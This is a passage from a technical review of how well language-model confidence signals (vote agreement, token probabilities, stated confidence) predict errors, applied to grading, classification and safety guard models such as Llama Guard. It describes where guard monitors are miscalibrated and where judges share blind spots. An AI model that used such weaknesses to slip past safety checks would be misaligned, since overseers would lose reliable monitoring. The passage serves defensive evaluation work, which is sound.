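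The explanation also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most frequent answer in human writing is often false.

### Further training and reasoning chains

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs instead of training it to match a distribution of text. Suppose the best available answer to a type of question is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The model gets the highest average reward by always giving that answer, so its agreement rate is 100% but its accuracy is 60%. Cross-entropy training would have pushed the model towards giving that answer 60% of the time. Real reinforcement learning may stop short of 100% agreement, but nothing in the reward prevents it.

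Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to separate the effects of different training methods. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example responses. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the training objective causes the miscalibration, rather than the ability to follow instructions itself. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they attribute miscalibration to instruction tuning more generally, which this comparison only partly supports.

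Other mechanisms may add to the problem. According to the review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. They also cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. A guard model that reviews someone else's text might avoid this last effect.

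Developers can reduce miscalibration through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for agreement among correct answers and disagreement among incorrect ones. Across four datasets, this cut average expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 57% compared with the starting model, while accuracy stayed competitive. The method requires training questions with known answers.

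Reasoning chains also cause agreement to differ from accuracy, but for a different reason. A model that must work through a maths problem usually cannot predict its final answer from the question alone, so it cannot make the adjustment described above. When base models reasoned about GSM8K problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the sampled answers was well below 1. This underconfidence would cause unnecessary reviews but few missed errors in a system that sends low-agreement cases to a human.

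Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match, which makes them harder to detect by checking for agreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning chain, using the same weights in both conditions. Each model answered every question eight times. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched rose from 0.61 without reasoning to 0.74 with it. This chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

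Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the benefit from voting changed little. But the remaining errors are harder to notice for someone who relies on disagreement as a warning.

### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined agreement on hard questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put GPQA Diamond and AIME questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and full GPT-4.1 (April 2025). AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. Several participants covered the same questions, so Ding could check whether an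 error recurred under different prompts.

Ding measured how well agreement predicted whether the majority answer was correct, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement helped in every case, but not enough to rely on alone. The table gives the GPQA results. The row with a reasoning prompt comes from a separate comparison with its own runners.

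| Model | Mean agreement | Majority correct | Correlation | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Share of those wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning prompt | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but no more accurate than mini. When agreement was at least 0.8, 52% of its answers were right, compared with about 35% (inferred from the table) when agreement was lower. For mini with the reasoning prompt, the corresponding figures were 72% and about 38%, so a threshold of 0.8 separates right answers from wrong ones much better for mini than for GPT-4.1.

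GPT-4.1's ECE on GPQA was 0.41, exactly the difference between its mean agreement and its accuracy, so the model was overconfident or exactly calibrated in every bin. Rescaling could remove much of that gap but would leave the correlation of 0.20 unchanged.

The runners did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 compared with 0.82), and each model was right 48% of the time. The differences in calibration and correlation were in the same direction as before but were too small to be conclusive with so few questions.

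Many of the errors were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried the question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data to see how agreement on wrong answers arises. For each question, they estimated how often GPT-4.1 picked each wrong answer, using only the other runners' samples, and then simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Letting the preferences differ between runners more than accounted for the rest. In a new test of five open-weight models with a fixed prompt, stable preferences explained nearly all of the agreement behind wrong majorities.

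So a wrong consensus mostly needs no special explanation: it is model error, which extra votes cannot reduce.

Some of the preference comes from an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of the questions. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. A developer who resamples a multiple-choice judgment should also change the order of the options, because this bias would look like confidence if the order stayed fixed.

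Agreement was more useful for deciding how many samples to draw than for deciding which questions to send to a larger model. A simulated rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model reached at most 36% accuracy across the three model sizes, compared with 40% for using mini on every question, because the hard questions went to a model that was more confident but no more accurate.

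### Errors that models share

Asking a model from another company might catch a model's stable errors. Ding tested three Claude models on the same 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet was also more accurate overall, by about two questions.

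The models often made the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 of the questions they shared, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Each model's general preference for certain letters would produce about 5 such matches on average. The overlap with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, while the overlap with Opus was weaker and could be due to chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a much larger comparison, also found that models often agree when both are wrong. The overlap is greater between models that have the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

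Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two judges each choose between two labels and are right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are right in about 62% of cases and both are wrong in about 22%. When they agree, they are then right only 74% of the time, which is hardly better than one judge alone.

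A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it among judges that choose the better of two responses. They converted the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their correlation was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test of judges and reward models, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

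On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the correlation among these three judges was 0.60 and their average accuracy fell from 92% to 71%. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, so voting did not help. Frontier and open-weight judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges on the same dataset and had the highest majority-vote accuracy, 71.3%. Adding a weaker judge can therefore improve a panel if that judge makes different mistakes.

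However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models can identify correct answers better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a reasoning chain. The paper also examines six cases in which all four models agreed on an answer that did not match the answer key. In two of them, the answer was correct but in an unexpected format. In the other four, the models had made the same mistake, such as giving a chemical energy per mole instead of per gram.

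### Token probability over a whole reasoning trace

A reasoning chain contains hundreds or thousands of token probabilities, so a single run might hold enough information to replace repeated sampling. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an ICML 2026 study, examines this idea on maths problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same work and gives detailed figures for five open-weight models on three sets of word problems: GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP.

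The simplest estimators need only one pass through the model. They average the token probabilities of either the final answer or the whole response. The final-answer average was badly saturated. For Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, its ECE equals the error rate on all three datasets. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy was 95.8% and ECE was 0.042. This would happen if the model gave its final answer a probability of almost exactly 1 every time, right or wrong. The result fits the earlier argument that a finished chain of reasoning largely determines the verdict token.

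Averaging over the whole response gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average for one model on GSM8K and found that it was similar for correct and incorrect responses at first, then slowly separated. They conclude that many small differences along the reasoning chain add up to a useful signal.

The ECE figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The table shows the whole-response average for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column is the sum of the ECE and the accuracy, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident throughout.

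| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.90 |
| SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.89 |
| GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.89 |

The confidence barely changes between SVAMP and GSMHard, even though accuracy on GSMHard is less than a third as high. The ECE is low on the easier sets probably largely because the model's typical token probability happens to be close to its accuracy there.

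Ma and colleagues also tested estimators that need extra passes. For one, they asked the model whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". This resembles a safety verdict, and it was usually better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer tokens. When they appended the question to the original response, the model didn't have to process everything again, which cut the extra tokens by 88% with similar calibration. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer's probabilities change. It had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it needed about five passes and a separate setting for each model and dataset.

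Recalibration with isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve from raw score to accuracy, greatly improved most of these scores, sometimes with as few as 50 labelled examples. But the fitted curves did not transfer reliably between datasets or models. For Llama-3.1-8B, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, while one fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.19. Using a Qwen model's curve on the Llama model raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.46.

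Trace length may also be a simpler explanation for why confidence over a whole trace predicts errors, because models tend to write more when they have difficulty with a problem. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, although the ranges overlapped substantially. A confidence score that falls as a trace gets longer could therefore predict errors by measuring only length.

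Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this for DeepConf, a method that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each chain by its lowest window average. The data were 8,000 chains, 16 for each of 500 maths problems, from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Mallappa compared correct and incorrect chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not affect the result.

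| Score | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Chain length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than chance. This is partly statistical, because token confidence drifts slowly up and down and a longer chain gives it more time to reach a low point. Most of this effect disappeared when Mallappa shuffled the tokens within a chain, which destroys the slow drift but keeps the same values.

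After the same correction for length, the mean confidence of the whole chain also predicted correctness no better than chance. That score is close to the average that Ma and colleagues recommend. They did not test for length separately, so it may account for some of their signal too. But Mallappa used one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare. DeepConf's original results came from much larger models and harder problems.

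Althoubi found that a higher answer probability in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. A threshold tuned in one mode could therefore do harm in the other. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. None beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

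Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of signal directly in *How Language Models Fail*, using three models on GPQA Diamond. They scored each signal by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a signal catches many failures with few false alarms. Agreement over 15 samples scored about 0.78, and token-level uncertainty from one response scored about 0.42. Combining them scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than agreement alone. All three models showed a gain, but each gain was small enough to be chance. A system that already draws several samples and receives token probabilities can try the combination without extra model calls.

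### Applying these results to safety verdicts

A safety verdict usually has two labels, so answers don't need to be grouped by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues treat questions with fixed options as a special case of their theory. The theory predicts that a guard model fine-tuned with cross-entropy on labelled prompts should be fairly well calibrated on similar prompts if it answers directly. This prediction does not cover guards trained by reinforcement learning, guards that reason before answering, or prompts that attackers have designed to look unlike the training data.

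Voting also loses one of its main advantages when there are only two labels. On an open-ended maths problem, the correct answer can still win the vote when a model reaches it in only 40% of runs, if the wrong answers are scattered. With two labels, all the wrong verdicts are the same, so a model that is right 40% of the time would produce a correct majority in 50 votes only about 6% of the time. Ding's results on two benchmarks are consistent with this. For mini, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, and 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, which has four options per question.

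The evidence on whole traces applies only to models that write a reasoning chain, not to a guard model that writes one word. For a guard that does reason, any confidence score should predict errors better than chain length does. An operator can often get chain length from the token count even if the provider hides token probabilities. Long chains signal errors in maths, but they may not in safety judgments, where a guard might write more just because a policy has many clauses to check.

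Disputed labels are a bigger obstacle. A maths problem has one right answer, but reasonable reviewers can disagree about whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose 60% of reviewers would call each prompt in a group unsafe, and a guard model gives each prompt a 0.6 probability of being unsafe. The guard is perfectly calibrated if each test label is the opinion of one randomly chosen reviewer, but it is underconfident by 0.4 if each label is the majority opinion of a large panel, because every "unsafe" verdict is then correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) of safety verdicts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the dataset's creators settled disagreements.

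Disputed labels can also make shared errors look more common than they are. If 8% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, three perfect judges will all appear to fail on exactly those cases, with an error correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for their open-weight judges, but those judges made many errors of their own. The more accurate the judges are, the more of their apparent errors could be errors in the labels. A developer would need people to review the case again before treating a unanimous "mistake" on a safety dataset as a blind spot.

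## Text classification and grading: direct comparisons

Text classification is more like a safety judgment than trivia is, because the model chooses from a fixed list of labels in its prompt and rarely has to recall a fact. Several studies have compared resampling agreement and token probability on the same labelled texts. They rank the two signals differently, largely because they sample votes in different ways, use different metrics and test different kinds of model.

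### Ten votes or one probability

When a model answers without a reasoning chain, its votes only estimate the token probability, so they should be the weaker signal. The broadest test of this is Cook and Song (2026), *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, which ran eleven open-weight models without reasoning on five datasets. The datasets had between 3 labels (for fact-checking) and 151 (for identifying what a user wants). The table gives averages over nine of the models. AUROC here measures how well each signal separates right labels from wrong ones.

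| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Token probability of the full label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Token probability of a letter that stands for the label | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the label is right | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
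| Stated confidence on a five-step scale | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |

Agreement was only slightly better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones, partly because Cook and Song drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the difference between logits. With two labels, a token probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.988, and ten votes are unanimous 88% of the time, compared with 35% at a temperature of 1. A text with a probability of 0.9 therefore usually gets the same score as one with 0.999. The ECE is consistent with this explanation, since adding it to the accuracy gives an upper limit of about 98% for the average agreement, which is probably close to that limit. A higher temperature would help, but with only a few votes, many confident verdicts would still get the same score.

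Many labels are longer than one token. The labels "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token, so its probability cannot distinguish them. Cook and Song add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a label $y$ and rescale over the whole set of labels:

$$s(y) = \sum_i \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}), \qquad \hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $t_i$ is token $i$ of the label, and $t_{<i}$ is the part of the label before it. Only the positions where labels diverge matter much, because once the tokens so far match a single label, the rest are forced. Skipping forced tokens cut the number of decoding steps by 88–96% on the three largest label sets and left the average AUROC at 0.764. Replacing each label with a letter needs only one step, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The same choice between skipping forced tokens and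 using letters arises for a moderation policy with many categories.

### Ties and the accuracy-rejection curve

Tied scores can also mislead researchers evaluating them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), a study from Amazon, summarizes each confidence score by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve. The area is large if accuracy rises quickly as the system rejects its least confident labels. But a score with few distinct values offers few thresholds, so researchers have to choose how to draw the curve between them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold.

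In a made-up example, a model votes four times on which of two labels fits each of 1,000 texts. All four votes agree on 800 texts, and 600 of those labels are right. Three votes agree on 150 texts, with 75 labels right, and the votes split evenly on the other 50, with 25 right.

| Rule | Share rejected | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 70% |
| Reject the even splits | 5% | 71% |
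| Accept only unanimous votes | 20% | 75% |
| Reject everything | 100% | 100%, by convention |

The stepwise area is 0.742 and the linear area is 0.845. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last segment, where the linear curve rises from 75% to 100% accuracy. No threshold can reach those accuracies because the 800 unanimous texts all have the same score, and rejecting some of them at random would leave accuracy at 75%. Breaking every tie at random gives an area of 0.745, so the stepwise area is slightly too low but much closer than the linear area.

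The same thing happened with real data. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four datasets: film reviews with two sentiment labels, film reviews with five, questions with ten topics, and search results with four degrees of relevance. They drew four samples at a temperature of 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, with token use given as a multiple of the tokens needed for a plain label.

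| Confidence score | Linear area | Stepwise area | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0 |

Agreement fell from first place to last. Token probability's result did not change, because token probability takes so many different values that the two curves nearly coincide. Random confidence scores had a stepwise area of 0.652. Agreement scored about 0.03 higher than that, and token probability scored about 0.07 higher at a quarter of agreement's cost.

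With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement similarly dropped from 0.814 to 0.703 and from first place to last of four. The comparison leaves out token probabilities for this model because Amazon's Bedrock service did not return them. Merdjanovska and colleagues also inspected the code of earlier studies and found that researchers commonly use scikit-learn's general-purpose auc() function, which joins points with straight lines. Older rankings based on this area may therefore overrate agreement and stated confidence.

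### Weighting the digits of a stated confidence

Stated confidence has nearly as many ties as agreement does. Across 872 film reviews with two sentiment labels, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

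The model has more information than the number it writes, because it assigns a probability to every digit it could have written. The hybrid that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose uses those probabilities to calculate an average:

$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,\big(10\,p_k + q_k\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the tens digit is $k$, $q_k$ is the probability that the units digit is $k$, and $c$ is a percentage. Suppose the model would write "95" with a probability of 0.7 and "60" with a probability of 0.3. If it writes "95", the interface returns the probabilities for the tens digit and for a units digit that follows a 9. The formula gives $10(0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 6) + 5 = 86$. The true average is 84.5, because the formula adds 5 in both cases but a 6 would have been followed by a 0. Correcting this would take an extra pass for each possible tens digit. The approximation is usually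 good enough, since the tens digit determines most of the value.

The hybrid had the highest stepwise area, 0.736, at 1.7 times the cost of a plain label. Averaging four stated confidences came close, with 0.734, but cost 6.8 times as much as a plain label. On the film reviews, the hybrid produced 630 different values and reached 98% accuracy after rejecting 28.1%. However, its AUROC was only 0.009 higher than that of ordinary stated confidence (0.670 vs. 0.661). AUROC counts a tie as half a win. Much of the gain in area may therefore come from breaking ties, and less from ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

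The method needs token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a simpler version for a model that states its confidence as a decimal. This version uses only the first digit after "0.", so it doesn't need to assume that the digits are independent. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so a 9 counts as 0.95.

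### Grading student answers

A language model that grades an answer against one item of a marking scheme gives a yes-or-no verdict, much like a guard model. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* compares three confidence scores for this task, using seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and three sets of student science answers. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. To measure agreement, the researchers ran each model five times at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.7.

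| Confidence score | ECE, all models | ECE, three small models | ECE, four large models | Brier score, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.223 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.241 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.244 |

The paper recommends stated confidence because it was the best calibrated and takes a fifth of the compute that agreement does. But the agreement scores were simply too high. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, which puts average agreement at about 97%, while roughly 74% of the verdicts were correct. This 0.23 gap accounts for essentially all of the ECE. Rescaling could remove much of it, but the paper compares only raw scores.

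Stated confidence had a smaller advantage, or none, at finding errors. Among the large models, its AUROC averaged 0.63 over the three datasets, compared with 0.64 for token probability. Token probability ranked the verdicts better on two of the datasets, even though its ECE was worse on all three.

Agreement did badly on both counts because it so often reached its maximum. Suppose a school wants to accept grades automatically, with at most 10% of the accepted grades wrong. On SciEntsBank, a set of short science answers, the school could accept an average of 31% of grades using the large models' stated confidence, 20% using token probability, and 0.4% using agreement. Even unanimous grades usually exceeded the 10% error limit, and the school could not set a stricter agreement threshold than unanimity.

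Other summaries of the votes do not help when there are two labels. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the entropy of the votes and the gap between the two most common grades. With a yes-or-no verdict, both order the cases exactly as the agreement rate does. On longer grading scales, they differ. For example, the agreement rate is 0.6 whether five votes split 3–2 or 3–1–1, but the gap is 0.2 for the first split and 0.4 for the second. Li and colleagues also warn that scores calculated from label counts fluctuate a lot when there are few samples.

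### A study in which agreement came first

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared agreement with stated confidence and a probe on the model's internal activations. They call agreement the most informative single signal of the three, though it took about ten times the compute. They did not measure token probability, so the study cannot show that agreement is better than token probability, even though its conclusion seems to contradict these results.

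Five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters answered factual questions and maths problems, ten times each at a temperature of 0.8. To compare the signals, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

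Here $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy, and bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, as in the formula for ECE. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is high if accuracy differs a lot between bins, so a high value means the score separates easy questions from hard ones. The last term depends only on the questions. The table covers the 842 questions that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

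| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The signals' ranking by ECE is the reverse of their ranking by Brier score. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence for each model and task, it stayed near the average accuracy and rarely went above 0.5. This gives it a low ECE but doesn't make it useful. Agreement was twice as good at separating the questions, which far outweighed its poorer calibration in the Brier score.

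Stated confidence also changed with the way the prompt asked for it. Ratings from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with ratings chosen from five phrases such as "fairly confident". Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the same model chose to pass when a wrong answer would lose points. The grading study used a scale from 1 to 10, so its good result for stated confidence may not extend to other scales.

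### Why the rankings differ

Comparing AUROC across the studies that measured both agreement and token probability shows how much depends on reasoning.

| Task and models | Votes | Agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five label sets, nine models, no reasoning | 10 at temperature 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Four label sets, Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4 at temperature 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Four label sets, Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4 at temperature 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
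| Grading, four large models | 5 at temperature 0.6–0.7 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Grading, three small models | 5 at temperature 0.6–0.7 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Turning on reasoning for Qwen3-32B, with the same weights and datasets, reversed the order and put agreement ahead of token probability. This is expected when the reasoning chain settles the verdict before the model writes it. But Merdjanovska and colleagues still found token probability slightly ahead by stepwise area (0.711 compared with 0.706), because agreement had so many ties. The grading study mixes models that reason with models that don't. Its highest AUROC, 0.728, came from the token probability of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning.

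Difficulty matters too, since agreement is informative only if it varies. The small Qwen2.5 models were wrong on most questions, and their ten answers often differed. The graders gave the same verdict nine times out of ten when resampled, so there was little variation to rank by. Hard questions don't guarantee variation, though. GPT-4.1's agreement was high even when its GPQA answers were wrong.

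Ding also compared signals on 50 of those four-option questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability of "True" when the model checked its own answer. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Averaging the signals' ranks gave an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone, but did not improve the correlation, which was 0.30.

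### The prompt can change the winner

Which signal does better can depend on where researchers read the token probability, even when the answers are fixed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open-weight models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated its token probability.

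| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence does better in the first row, and token probability does better in the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better signal switched from one to the other by more than chance could explain. The difference in ECE between the two signals shifted by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size of 0.304 with the question alone.

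Most of the shift came from the instruction. Telling the model to give only a short answer, without mentioning confidence, raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722. A likely reason is that the model might start with a full sentence after a bare question, so a short answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong.

Fixed labels remove much of this problem. When the models chose a lettered option and both prompts asked for a letter, the AUROC difference shifted by only 0.043 on average, and the better signal never changed. Calibration was less stable. ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets for Qwen3.5-9B.

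Thresholds and calibration curves are therefore specific to one prompt. In their main experiment, Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic curve under one prompt and applied it under the other. The Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 higher than with a curve fitted under the prompt in use. An operator who edits a guard model's policy text should expect to tune its threshold again. Kim and Kang did not test agreement, but it may also depend on the prompt, since the votes are sampled from the probabilities that the prompt produces.

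The best signal can also depend on what an operator wants to find. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) studies content moderation using a score for how much a model's answers to several sub-questions about a comment differ. For one model, this score was better than the model's own confidence at finding comments on which human raters disagreed. The model was often confident about sarcastic or coded comments that split the raters. But its confidence worked better for choosing which automatic decisions to pass to a human to limit the consequences of mistakes.

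## Guard models that answer without reasoning

A guard model such as Llama Guard gives its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", in the first word of its output. After "unsafe" it names the category of harm. A developer who needs only the verdict and its confidence can stop at the first word, because a single pass over the input produces the logits of both labels. Repeated runs would add no information.

The token probability takes little compute to read, but it comes from a model trained on particular kinds of text. An operator needs to know whether the probability still matches accuracy on other kinds, such as attackers' prompts or logs from a software agent.

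### Nine guards in 2024

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine open-weight guards on twelve datasets. Six judge both prompts and responses, and three judge only responses. The table gives each guard's average ECE on seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses, with the range in brackets.

| Guard | ECE on prompts (%) | ECE on responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) |
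| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 (12.2–34.7) | 23.2 (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 (8.0–50.5) | 26.1 (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 (8.2–59.4) | 19.4 (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) |

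WildGuard had the best average on prompts and MD-Judge had the best on responses, but both averages were poor. The most common fault was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

No guard was well calibrated on every dataset. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68% on the HarmBench prompts, while WildGuard had 34% and 6%. All the HarmBench prompts are unsafe, but 69% of the prompts in the OpenAI dataset are safe. A guard that flags too little therefore makes confident mistakes on HarmBench, and one that flags too much makes them on the OpenAI dataset. Much of the ECE probably reflects a difference between the guard's definition of unsafe and the one used by the dataset's creators.

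### Adversarial prompts and unfamiliar writers

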